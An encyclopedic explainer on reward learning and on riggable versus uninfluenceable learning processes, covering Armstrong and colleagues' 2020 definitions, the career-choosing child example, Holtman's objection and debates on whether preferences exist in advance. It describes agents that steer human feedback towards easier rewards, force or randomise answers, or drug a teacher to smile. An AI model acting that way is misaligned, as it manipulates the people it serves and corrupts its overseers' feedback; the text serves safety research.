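# Reward-learning agents and influence on human preferences without bias

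## How an agent learns what a person wants while acting

Reward learning is a family of methods in which an artificial agent learns its goal from a person instead of having a programmer specify it. The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a high score. The rule that assigns the score is the reward function. If the agent learns this rule from a person while also acting on the world, its actions can affect the person and, through the person, the rule. An action may reveal a reward the person already had in mind, push the person towards one answer, or change which answer results while leaving every answer as probable as before. AI safety researchers call the last of these influence without bias.

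Designers turned to learned rewards because writing a good reward function by hand is hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares the job to designing the scoring of a game. A designer usually starts with a simple proxy for what the user wants, sees the agent find an easy, unintended behaviour that scores well, patches the function, and repeats the process. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer a person's rewards or preferences from their behaviour, as described in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong). In learning from human feedback, a person judges what the agent does during training, and the agent fits a model of the reward function to those judgements. If the agent finds an exploit, the person can mark it down.

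Learning the reward and maximising it are usually separate stages. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that has only one lifetime and does both in it. Such an agent can optimise the person's feedback. If a "yes" would lead to a reward function that is easier to satisfy than a "no" would, an agent that can foresee this has a reason to prefer the "yes". It can influence the answer without lies or threats, by choosing whom to ask or whether to ask at all. Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algorithm that nominally asks a user for a secret password but has an incentive to tell the user what it is, because a correct entry indirectly earns the algorithm reward.

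### The formal model

The model in the 2020 paper has a fixed number of turns, n. On each turn, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, each from a finite set. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and a history that covers all n turns is a complete history. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action after each history, which may involve chance.

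An environment, μ, is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent's actions. It gives the probability of each possible observation after every history and next action. The agent does not know which environment is the real one, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that assigns a probability to each. It then updates by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability toward the environments that made the actual observations more likely. For a given policy and environment, the probability of a history is the product, over all turns, of the probability that the policy picks the action taken and the probability that the environment returns the observation received. Averaging this over environments, weighted by the prior, gives P(h | π, ξ), the probability the agent assigns to history h under policy π.

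A reward function, R, assigns each complete history a number that measures how good that whole course of events was. Textbook reinforcement learning usually scores each turn separately, but adding up those scores gives a function of this kind.

The learning process, ρ, is the rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The definition does not require learning in the everyday sense. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning and manipulating learning*, accepts that it also covers an AI that writes down its own reward function and then obeys it. He considered reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved rules, but decided against it because people generally count "ask your programmer" as learning, even though an agent can interfere with that too. The definition is also broad because of his view of preferences. He argues that observable facts alone do not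 establish what a person prefers, so a designer has to choose a rule that leads from facts to preferences. The learning process is that rule, whether the designer chose it well or badly.

The value of a policy is the reward the agent expects from it:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories, each weighted by its probability under the policy. For each history, the inner sum runs over reward functions. It scores the history by each function and weights the score by the probability the agent would have learnt to assign to that function by the end of the history.

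An ordinary agent, with a fixed reward function, can raise its score only by bringing about histories that the function rates highly. The agent in this formula can also raise its score by bringing about histories after which an easier reward function applies, because the term P(R | h, ρ) depends on the history. Mathematically, it is still a standard maximiser of a single combined reward function, since the inner sum assigns a number to each complete history. Armstrong and colleagues note that nobody can tell from the combined function whether the learning process behind it was open to manipulation, so their definitions apply to the process rather than the agent's behaviour.

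The model also makes the strong assumption that the agent knows ρ and all the relevant probabilities, so the agent can work out, before it asks anything, how each answer would change its reward function. A reader of one of Armstrong's posts objected that the problem is serious only if the agent models how its own actions affect the feedback it will get, and suggested building agents that don't. Such an agent might still learn the same behaviour by trial and error.

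A commenter on Armstrong's *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (2018) proposed that the agent judge its plans by its present estimate of the reward function and ignore what it is about to learn. Armstrong answered that the present estimate is itself a product of the agent's earlier actions. A household robot can illustrate a second difficulty. The robot thinks its job is equally likely to be cooking or washing. Cooking some pizzas is worth 1 if the job is cooking, wiping up a mud stain is worth ½ if the job is washing, and each working turn subtracts 1/20 from the reward. Entering the kitchen fixes the job as cooking.

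At the start, the best plan is to cook and then wash, which takes three working turns and has an expected value of (1 + ½)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6. But once the robot has cooked, its estimate puts all the probability on cooking. Washing off the mud stain is then worth nothing to it, so it predictably abandons the plan and stops after one turn. Under its initial estimate, that outcome is worth only ½ − 1/20 = 0.45. The value formula avoids this problem because it judges every plan, at every moment, by the reward function that the agent will hold at the end, but this also gives the agent the second lever.

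### The child and its parents

Armstrong and colleagues use one small example throughout their paper. A child choosing between two careers does not know whether its reward function should be R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. It learns by asking a parent. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the first answer determines the reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so R_B yields 10 and R_D yields 1, whatever else happens.

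The simplest version lasts a single turn. The child can take two actions (ask the mother, ask the father) and can hear two answers, so there are four possible histories. There are also four environments, one for each pair of answers the parents would give if asked.

| Environment | Mother would say | Father would say | History if the child asks the mother | History if the child asks the father |
|---|---|---|---|---|
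| BB | banker | banker | mother, "banker" | father, "banker" |
| BD | banker | doctor | mother, "banker" | father, "doctor" |
| DB | doctor | banker | mother, "doctor" | father, "banker" |
| DD | doctor | doctor | mother, "doctor" | father, "doctor" |

The learning process depends only on the answer, not on which parent gave it or what the other parent would have said. It assigns probability 1 to R_B after either history that contains "banker", and to R_D after either history that contains "doctor".

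Suppose the child gives probability p to its mother saying "banker" and probability q to its father saying it. Under the value formula, asking the mother is worth 10 × p + 1 × (1 − p), which is 1 + 9p, and asking the father is worth 1 + 9q. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the two values are 9.1 and 5.5, so the child asks its mother. The formula favours the parent who is more likely to give the answer that is easy to satisfy, whether or not that parent knows anything about careers or the child.

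### Revealing, biasing and influencing without bias

Armstrong's informal introduction to the paper uses a simpler example, in which someone has tossed a coin but nobody has seen how it landed. The agent should maximise one reward function if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails.

Before the agent looks at the coin, it considers the two reward functions equally likely. Looking makes it certain which one to follow, but that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the reward function depends only on which environment is real, so the agent can discover it but cannot alter it.

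The agent can also turn the coin to heads, choosing its reward function and so knowing in advance which one it will end up with. This is bias because the agent's choice of policy changes the expected reward function, the average of the possible functions weighted by their probabilities. Turning the coin to heads changes that average from an equal mix of the two functions to just one of them.

The agent can also toss the coin again. Heads and tails are still equally likely, so the expected reward function doesn't change, and a test that checks only for a shift in that average won't detect a problem. But the coin may now show tails where it showed heads before. If its first position reflected somebody's wishes, the agent has replaced them with the result of a toss. Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* traces the problem to agents that randomise their preferences as a sort of artificial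 learning when real learning is slow or incomplete. For example, a robot that would have to wait an hour for its owner's decision can instead choose at random and spend the hour working.

The parent example can show all three patterns with the same learning process. Which pattern appears depends on the child's prior belief about how the mother's and father's answers are related.

In the discussion of his post *Reward function learning*, Armstrong (2018) wrote that when an AI asks a human about their preferences, both learn something about those preferences, and the human also forms new ones. He thought these effects cannot be cleanly separated. He also thought forming new preferences is essential because human preferences are so contradictory and unfinished, even though it creates the main opportunity for manipulation. If he is right, a designer cannot eliminate influence just by forbidding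 the agent to ask questions that change people.

### Where the terms come from

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) described a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives an agent a motive to manipulate the selection of its values. The distinction between bias and the subtler kind of influence developed later, in posts and comments from 2016 to 2018. In a comment on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a learning process is unbiased when no sequence of actions can shift its expected result. He argued that it is enough for the person's values not to depend on anything the agent does, for instance because they were fixed before its first action, and that people usually assume this. Armstrong replied that an unchanged expectation does not guarantee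 good behaviour. His counterexample, which came from Jessica Taylor, another researcher in the field, was an AI that forces the human to answer a question at random.

Armstrong was meanwhile working on a formal treatment with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau. The definitions took their present form in the 2020 paper they wrote with Shane Legg for the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. By then, Armstrong had replaced "biasable" with "riggable" in *Reward function learning*, on the grounds that people already used the older word for too many things. "Biased" and "unbiased" processes are therefore the same as "riggable" and "unriggable" ones. Bias in this sense is a property of a learning process and an agent's prior, not an error in human reasoning or prejudice against a social group.

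## Actions that reveal a reward already fixed

Looking at a coin that has already landed is the simplest case of an uninfluenceable learning process. In *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021), Armstrong says informally that, with such a process, learning about someone's preferences is the same as learning objective facts about the universe.

### The definition

The learning process ρ works from the complete history, and the agent's own actions make up half of that. A fact that the agent merely discovers should depend on the environment μ, which the agent did not choose. But the agent never observes μ directly. Armstrong and colleagues bridge the gap with a second rule, η, which gives the probability of each reward function on the supposition that a particular environment is the real one. The agent averages η over its beliefs at the end of the history:

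P(R | h, η, ξ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

The last term is the probability that Bayes' rule gives to environment μ after history h, starting from the prior ξ. The process ρ is uninfluenceable, given ξ, if there is a single η for which this average equals P(R | h, ρ) for every reward function and every complete history. The designer need not have thought of this η.

Putting the average into the value formula and rearranging with Bayes' rule gives:

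V(π) = Σ_μ P(μ | ξ) · Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · Σ_R P(R | η, μ) · R(h)

The policy π now appears only in the probability of each history, and the weights on the reward functions depend only on the environment. The agent can still raise its score by bringing about histories that rate highly, and learning which environment it is in may help. But it gains nothing by steering towards histories after which an easier reward function applies. The expected reward function is the average of η over the prior. Since this average does not depend on π, every uninfluenceable process is also unbiased.

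Armstrong and colleagues draw the difference as two causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow means that one quantity directly affects another. In the graph for learning processes in general, arrows run from the policy to the actions and from the environment to the observations. Actions and observations form the history, and an arrow runs from the complete history to the reward function, so a path leads from the policy to the reward function. In the graph for uninfluenceable processes, the arrow into the reward function comes from the environment, and no path leads there from the policy. This second graph resembles those in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), which studies whether very capable agents will always find ways to bypass their intended objectives by shortcutting the reward signal. Both graphs keep an arrow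 from the history to the final score because the agent's actions would not matter without it.

In the second graph, the history is still evidence about the reward function because the environment affects both. An agent gains nothing by faking this evidence, just as someone who holds a thermometer over a candle knows why it reads high and learns nothing about whether they have a fever. If the child from the career example could force its mother to say "banker", she would say it in every environment. Bayes' rule would then leave the child's beliefs about the environment unchanged, and the average over η would stay the same. A process that still counted the forced answer as evidence would fail the definition if an honest parent might have said "doctor".

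### Parents who always agree

Suppose the child knows that its parents agree but doesn't know on what. Its prior puts probability ½ on BB, the environment in which both would say "banker", and ½ on DD, in which both would say "doctor". Let η pick R_B with certainty in BB and R_D with certainty in DD. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", only BB remains possible, so the average over η gives R_B probability 1. The learning process also gives R_B probability 1, because it is based on the answer. The same agreement holds for the other three histories, so the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5, so the child has no reason to prefer one.

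Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the example in which asking takes time and the agent moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money lies one step north of its starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Reaching the money earns 10 under R_B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. An agent that asks nobody keeps equal weight on the two reward functions.

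When the parents agree, heading straight for the money is worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking the father and then acting on his answer takes three turns and is worth (9.7 + 0.7)/2 = 5.2. The longer trip to the mother is worth 5.0. The trained agents settled on asking the father. Asking either parent is worth the detour because the answer tells the agent which way to go, and the father is closer than the mother.

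The child has to be certain that its parents agree. If it gave even a small probability to BD, the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", no η would fit. The reward function in BD would have to be both R_B, to match what the child learns from its mother, and R_D, to match what it learns from its father. The same learning process can therefore be uninfluenceable for one agent and influenceable for another with a different prior.

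### The earlier version

An earlier form of the definition refers to the world's starting state. Armstrong (2017), in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, used partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the world is in some state at each moment and the agent may see only part of that state. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, he calls a learning process initial-state determined if each possible starting state has its own probabilities over reward functions, and the agent is uncertain about its reward only because it doesn't know which state the world started in.

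*Reward function learning* gives the example of a household robot whose owner has either cooking or washing in mind from the start. The robot thinks the two equally likely, and nothing it does changes which one the owner wants. When it enters the owner's room, the owner tells it which job to do.

This definition is too narrow on its own, because a model may leave an event to chance until after the start. In Armstrong's example, an agent waits for a human to confirm the reward function. The model picks the answer, 0 or 1 with equal probability, only after the agent has waited, so no starting state contains it. But one can redraw the model so that the starting state already contains the answer the human will give. Armstrong therefore calls a process uninfluenceable if it is initial-state determined in some counterfactually equivalent model. Roughly, two models are counterfactually equivalent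 if they agree about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. The 2020 definition leaves this step to whoever lists the environments, and the list for the child already has a separate environment for each pair of answers.

### Learning the wrong fact

An uninfluenceable process can still be a bad one, and Armstrong gives some examples in *Reward function learning*. A constant process, which assigns the same probabilities to reward functions whatever happens, is uninfluenceable because η can be the same in every environment. Learning what someone wants and doing the opposite is uninfluenceable too. For the child, this means swapping the labels so that "banker" leads to R_D and "doctor" to R_B. If the parents always agree, swapping η to match still satisfies the definition. A robot that takes orders only from an infant who answers at random also has an uninfluenceable process.

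*Learning and manipulating learning* adds a stranger case, based on the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI has to find out whether humans prefer cake or death. It could ask a guard at random and treat the answer as true, or it could first make sure which guard is honest and then ask that one. Armstrong counts only the first procedure as proper learning.

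He reasons that an answer of "cake" teaches the AI something about the world, because it rules out two of the four possibilities, namely that the guard is honest and humans prefer death, and that the guard is lying and humans prefer cake. Suppose that, under the more careful procedure, the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is honest, expects him to say "cake", and would find death easier to provide. It can stop investigating just short of certainty and never have to commit itself, or it can use the delay to gain control of the guard and make him say "death".

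But the first procedure gives no information about what humans want, because a guard picked at random says "cake" half the time, whatever the humans prefer. It also fails the 2020 definition of uninfluenceable if the AI's policy picks the guard, because the guards always contradict each other and so the choice changes the answer.

Armstrong accepts such results because he thinks designers must decide how an AI learns before they decide what it learns. The definition is meant to exclude an AI that writes "cake" or "death" on the ground and then obeys what it wrote, or one that forces a guard's answer. It ensures that the AI learns about some variable it does not control, but designers must choose the right variable separately.

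Even this limited guarantee is hard to obtain. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process which humans can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be open to bias. The designer of an uninfluenceable process therefore has to settle many details in advance. In the child example, these include exactly what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong acknowledges that it may be impossible to make good processes uninfluenceable, and suggests that designers might accept a little bias in exchange for other good qualities.

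### Holtman's objection

Koen Holtman, who has published mathematical work on AI safety, argued in a comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* that the definition of "uninfluenceable" is most likely a dead end. He supports defining safety properties mathematically, but doubts that this property has the effect implied by its name. His example is a reward function, R_S, that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles over the whole history. The learning process gives R_S probability 1 after every history, so it is constant and therefore uninfluenceable. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling.

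In the causal graph, the drug works through the arrow from the history to the final score, which the definition leaves in place. The example therefore doesn't contradict anything Armstrong and colleagues prove. They claim that an agent cannot manipulate an uninfluenceable learning process, and Holtman's agent manipulates the teacher but leaves the learning process unchanged. However, they introduce the problem as an agent manipulating the human in order to manipulate what it learns. Their definition removes that motive, but the agent may still have others, for example if its reward depends on the person's mood or spoken approval.

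The objection also applies to processes that do learn something. If both of the child's possible reward functions included a bonus for parental praise, the child would have a reason to extract praise by any available means, even if it had learnt honestly which career to pursue.

R_S is a bad reward function, but the definition was never meant to pick good ones, so it leaves the designer with much of the original task of writing a reward function by hand. Someone has to make sure that every reward function the process might select penalises drugging the teacher and every other way of producing a smile that the teacher would not want.

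Holtman would still want an agent to have the property, but he thinks it needs further constraints. He suggests that stating them would require a model that separates the teacher's state of mind more explicitly from the rest of the environment. He finds such models in work by Everitt and colleagues and in his own research on counterfactual planning, and would use them to define safety as the absence of an incentive to affect certain things. He would also look for useful constraints on the agent's actual surroundings before trying to build them into its learning process.

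Holtman's second worry is about the prior. If an agent can in fact influence its reward function, a prior that rules this out is a strange assumption about the world, and the agent may behave unsafely or wastefully as a result. Holtman was not satisfied with any toy example he tried to construct, but the child on the grid can provide a simple one. Suppose the child is certain that its parents agree, when in fact its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". The process is uninfluenceable given that prior. The child asks its father because he is closer, and becomes a doctor, but it would have become a banker if its mother had been closer. Its choice of parent therefore decides its career, even though it has no motive to steer the outcome.

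### Whether the reward exists in advance

An uninfluenceable process needs a fact to learn, and the obvious candidate is what the person already wants. Armstrong argued in the discussion of *Reward function learning* that the AI and the person both learn something about the person's preferences from a question, but that the question also creates new preferences. If so, what the person already wanted is hard to isolate.

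The definition clearly covers only what the AI learns. It can also cover what the human learns, if the person already had the preference but hadn't noticed it. A preference that the person forms in response to the question is different, because the agent's action helped create it. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether to cook or wash, and the owner says "cook". The owner may have known this beforehand, only just realised it, or decided on the spot, perhaps because the robot mentioned cooking first. The robot hears the same answer in all three cases. Armstrong also sees no clear concept of manipulation that distinguishes it from helping a person sort out their preferences.

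Armstrong thinks it is not enough for an agent to ask only about preferences that people have already settled. He gives his reason in remarks published by the Future of Life Institute, where he describes human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and considers only the last of these really hard to deal with. Most of the time, people have not considered their whole situation. If a dubious politician wins an election and starts acting in an authoritarian way, a voter's existing values may not settle whether to treat this as tyranny and resist it, or as a normal part of democracy and oppose it by democratic means. Psychological research by Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and others similarly treats preferences as something people often construct when they have to choose.

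A reader replied that a designer could separate the effects by controlling what data the AI uses. The person would label descriptions of the world with how much they value them, and a statistical regression would fit a rule to those examples to predict the value of other descriptions. Only the labels would affect the estimate, just as Netflix cannot base its recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless it has Blockbuster's data. The reader agreed that people must be able to form new preferences, but saw no need for the AI to forecast them. The AI could act on its current best guess, request whichever labels would be most informative, and remain open to change.

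This makes the estimate depend only on the labels, but the agent that requests the labels can still influence them. Armstrong objected that an AI could manipulate people through its choice of questions. A series of questions might end with the person apparently asking for a lobotomy and a permanent supply of pleasure drugs. He thought the AI would count those questions as extremely informative and seek them out.

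The reader answered that a question carries little information if the AI already knows the answer. Armstrong said the problem was that this holds if the AI asks because it needs information, but a designer may instead have programmed the AI to treat the human's answer as an endorsement. The AI then has reason to obtain a "yes" even when it can predict it. The reader also proposed that the AI should never expect a series of questions to shift its estimate on average. Armstrong pointed out that this was his definition of an unbiased process. An unbiased process can still be influenceable, so meeting this condition does not show that the AI is learning a preference the person already had.

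A separate argument, in the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, was about whether values exist before the agent acts. One commenter described two positions. The optimist (the commenter had in mind the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell) thinks a learning process should obviously treat a person's true values as a fact about the initial state. In this view, inverse reinforcement learning already does so, and the alternatives risk bias and influence.

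The pessimist's first premise is that a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, don't exist at the initial time, because people construct them through reflection. If so, a model in which values already exist and produce behaviour is inaccurate, and an agent that relies on it will learn the wrong values. The agent would have to interpret the person instead of recovering a fact about the past, and somehow avoid bias and influence.

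A second commenter rejected the premise, arguing that values are implicit in the algorithm the human brain runs and that an algorithm comes before its output. The commenter granted that the same algorithm can be interpreted as pursuing different, incompatible goals, but expected some form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to select the interpretations that people would accept as correct. The commenter also asked why anyone should care about values that appear only after a long period of reflection. Someone who does care where their reflection will lead already holds that concern as a value.

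The appeal to Occam's razor is doubtful. The post *reward learning summary* models a human as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Once an agent has learnt exactly how the person behaves, observing them gives no further evidence about which combination is right. For example, a planner that always picks the best option under R behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst option under −R. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a preference for simplicity does not solve this problem. Their argument concerns behaviour, but the commenter meant the algorithm that produces it, which contains more information. Even with the full algorithm, one would still need a rule for deciding which part of it counts as the goal.

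The first commenter then revised the premise, which had conflated terminal values with what the commenter called ambitious values. Ambitious values are coherent and concern how the universe should be in the long run. Narrow values concern matters such as whether a person is having a nice time now or is in control of their AI systems, and they need not be coherent. The commenter now claimed that the brain's algorithm produces both behaviour and, through reflection, ambitious values. Ambitious values therefore come too late to cause the behaviour from which inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer them. Caring about the outcome of one's own reflection is a narrow value, so a person can have it now without yet having the values that reflection will produce.

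This makes an uninfluenceable process more realistic for narrow values. The commenter found it plausible that many or most of them exist at the start and that inverse reinforcement learning could recover them. The remaining difficulty was how an AI smarter than its overseers could pursue aims that look incoherent to it. For ambitious values, the only plausible method the commenter saw was to rely on a process of reflection that people trust. But people who trusted such a process could use it to decide directly what the AI should do, and would gain little by using it to find values first.

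The 2020 definition does not require the person to have the preference at the start. An environment specifies how the world would respond to every possible sequence of actions, including how a person would answer a question after a week alone, so that answer can be a fact about the environment even if the person has no opinion today. Counterfactual learning relies on facts of this kind. Armstrong told the first commenter that, on this view, narrow values are the same under many imagined circumstances, while ambitious ones depend on the details. If the owner would say "cook" when the robot mentions cooking first and "wash" when it mentions washing first, both answers are facts about the environment, and the definition does not determine which one the robot should learn.

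## Actions that bias what the agent learns

A household robot that mentions cooking first to get the answer "cook" is choosing its own job. A learning process is unbiased if it leaves the agent no choice of this kind.

### The definition

Armstrong and colleagues start with the expected reward function after a complete history h, which is a weighted average:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R

The average is itself a reward function, because it gives a number to every complete history.

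The process is unbiased, given the prior ξ, if the following sum is the same for every policy π, starting from any history hₘ:

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h)

Here h runs over the complete histories that continue hₘ. In an unbiased process, whatever has happened so far, the agent cannot change its plans in a way that changes the reward function it expects to end up with. If some change of plan alters the sum, the process is biased. Comparing all policies from the start is enough to find any bias, because a plan made at the start can include whatever the agent might do later.

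In the one-turn version of the career example, the mother says "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q. Asking the mother leads to the expected reward function p·R_B + (1 − p)·R_D, and asking the father leads to q·R_B + (1 − q)·R_D. The process is unbiased only if these are equal, which requires p = q. Whether the parents tend to agree doesn't affect this test. Asking the mother instead of the father changes the child's expected reward by 9(p − q).

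An earlier post, *rigged reward learning*, has a slightly stricter definition, which requires the expected probability of each reward function to stay the same under every policy. The 2020 paper requires this only of the average reward function. The definitions agree when there are two reward functions, because the average then determines both probabilities, but they can differ when there are more.

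The same post uses a graph to show when an agent has a reason to exploit bias. The horizontal axis is the probability that one of two reward functions is correct, and a curve shows how much reward the agent could expect at each probability if it learned nothing more. For the child, this curve is the straight line 1 + 9q, where q is now the probability of R_B. Because the line is straight, learning about its career would not increase the child's reward on average. But the line slopes upward, so the child gains by making R_B more probable. It would have no such motive only if the line were horizontal, with both careers equally rewarding.

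### Expected evidence and expected reward

If a process is unbiased, the agent can also assign an expected reward function to an unfinished history, because the answer doesn't depend on what it plans to do next. Then for every possible action a,

e(hₘ) = Σₒ P(o | hₘa, ξ) · e(hₘao)

where o is the next observation. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler can choose which fair bets to make over a fixed number of rounds, and will usually end up richer or poorer, but no betting strategy changes the average outcome.

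Beliefs obey the same rule. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky derives it from basic probability theory. If H is a hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of what one will believe after looking. If E would raise one's confidence in H, the absence of E must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of people who broke this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The accusers took both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt, because they held that witches pretend to be good. Philosophers worry similarly about experiments that are certain to raise someone's confidence in a claim whether or not it is true. *Updating for Externalists* describes designing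 such an experiment as self-delusion.

Yudkowsky's rule applies only to propositions whose truth is fixed. The blog post *Desire Reflection* discusses the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's version of the rule, which says that what you believe now should match what you expect to believe later. A reader pointed out that someone running the high hurdles today and the low hurdles tomorrow will believe tomorrow that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but this is no reason to believe it today. The author agreed that the principle fails for propositions that can become true or false in the meantime. "My reward function is R_B" is such a proposition if the agent's next action settles it.

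*Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) applied the rule to values. An agent that thinks two goals are equally likely to be correct may look for more information, but must not be able to push its estimate in a chosen direction. As the title suggests, Armstrong already thought an agent could satisfy this requirement and still do harm.

Ryan Carey commented that the idea roughly matches the philosophical principle of Desire Reflection. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius, 2007) introduced the principle, arguing that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. The match is loose, as a case in *Desire Reflection* can show. Mary buys a $1 lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without a ticket, she could win only through an unlikely administrative error. Later she forgets whether she bought one and learns whether she won. Either way, she will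 then hope she didn't buy it, since she would be a dollar better off. Mary can foresee this and is still right to buy the ticket. She only ever wants money, so her reward function is constant and nothing has biased it. An unbiased process keeps the expected reward function steady, but the agent can still predict that particular choices will come to look better or worse.

### Parents who are known to disagree

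Bias is most extreme when the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". The prior puts all its probability on the environment BD, so p is 1 and q is 0. In the only two possible histories, the child either asks its mother and gets the reward function R_B, or asks its father and gets R_D. The child therefore chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask, which Armstrong and colleagues say is not really learning at all. It asks its mother and gets a reward of 10, instead of the 1 it would get by asking its father.

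So far the child has given nothing up, because R_B gives 10 and R_D gives 1 whichever parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother under both reward functions.

| Action | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Reward function the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D |

Both reward functions give the child 1 more for asking its father than for asking its mother. But the child still asks its mother, because it compares the 9 it will get under R_B after asking her with the 1 it will get under R_D after asking its father. It would do the same if the penalty for asking its mother were anything below 9.

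Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, under every reward function the learning process could select, the first policy's best possible result is worse than the second policy's worst possible result.

This condition is demanding, and a weaker one based on averages would class sensible behaviour as bad. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely to be correct. An agent can do nothing, which scores 0 under both, or find out which is correct and pursue it, which scores 1 under the correct function and −2 under the other. Averaged over the two possible discoveries, the second plan scores −½ under each function, so it looks worse than doing nothing even though it always scores 1 under the correct function.

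One commenter on Armstrong's work illustrated the problem with an example. A designer makes sure that asking a person's permission always scores higher than acting without it. If the agent gives the person heroin without asking, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that assigns 5 to giving heroin and 7 to asking first. If it asks, the person says no, and it learns a function that assigns −1 to giving heroin and 1 to asking first. Both functions follow the designer's rule, but the agent still gives the heroin without asking, because doing so earns 5 and asking earns only 1.

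The household robot in *Reward function learning* wastes effort in a similar way. In this version, levers set its job to cooking or washing. The robot cooks, then walks to the lever, pushes it to "cooking", and stops. The walk produces no food and uses up turns, so skipping it would be better under both reward functions. The robot makes the walk only to set its job to the cooking it has already done. If the pizzas are worth 1 and each turn subtracts 1/20, as before, pushing the lever raises the value of the cooking from ½ to 1, and the robot will take up to nine extra turns to do it. Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on their grid that made a comparable detour to get an answer that was already known.

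The lever also causes trouble for Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action partly from the reward the agent receives at the time. When the robot cooks, it still thinks cooking is only 50% likely to be its job, so it counts the pizzas as worth ½, although its plan will make them worth 1. In an unbiased process, the current probability equals the average of the possible final probabilities. *Reward function learning* shows that the agent can then score each reward as it arrives and still rank its future actions as it would if it waited until the end.

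### Two results about sacrifice

Proposition 6 in the 2020 paper states that an agent that maximises its value with an unbiased learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is by contradiction.

Here, the wasteful policy is the one the agent follows, and the better policy is the one it should have followed. For each reward function, one can set a threshold that is higher than any score the wasteful policy can get and lower than any score the better policy can get. The agent's score on the reward function it learns is therefore always below that function's threshold under the wasteful policy and above it under the better policy. If the threshold of the learnt function is the same on average under both policies, the better policy has the higher value, so an agent that maximises value would not have chosen the wasteful one.

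The bar's average height depends on how likely the agent is to learn each reward function. With two functions, being unbiased fixes those probabilities, so the proof works. Armstrong and colleagues extend the argument to any number of functions by assuming that the bar of an average function is the average of the bars. That assumption can fail, and with four functions the proposition can be false. Suppose an agent chooses action a or b and then sees a fair coin land heads or tails. The table gives the reward function the agent learns after each of the four histories.

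| What happened | Score for a, heads | Score for a, tails | Score for b, heads | Score for b, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, heads | 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| a, tails | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, heads | 10 | 10 | 9 | −9 |
| b, tails | 10 | 10 | −9 | 9 |

The first two rows average to (10, 10, 0, 0), and so do the last two. The expected reward function is therefore the same whichever action the agent takes, so the process is unbiased by the 2020 definition. Under the function it learns, the agent always scores 1 if it takes a and 9 if it takes b, so it takes b. But every row gives a higher score to both results of a than to either result of b, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. In the terms of the proof, the bars for the first two functions lie between 0 and 1 and those for the last two between 9 and 10, so the average height depends on the action.

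The stricter definition in *rigged reward learning* avoids this problem. It counts the process as biased because taking b instead of a lowers the probability of the first function from ½ to 0. When every function keeps its expected probability, the average height of the bar cannot change, and the proof works for any number of functions. All the examples in the 2020 paper use two reward functions, so the problem doesn't affect them.

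By Theorem 7, a learning process is biased if and only if some affine relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and leaves the rest of the learning process unchanged. It is affine if it preserves averages, so that a half-and-half mix of two functions becomes a half-and-half mix of their replacements. The penalty for asking the mother is an affine relabelling because it subtracts the same amount from both functions. The child's process was already biased before the penalty, and adding the penalty made that bias show up as lost reward.

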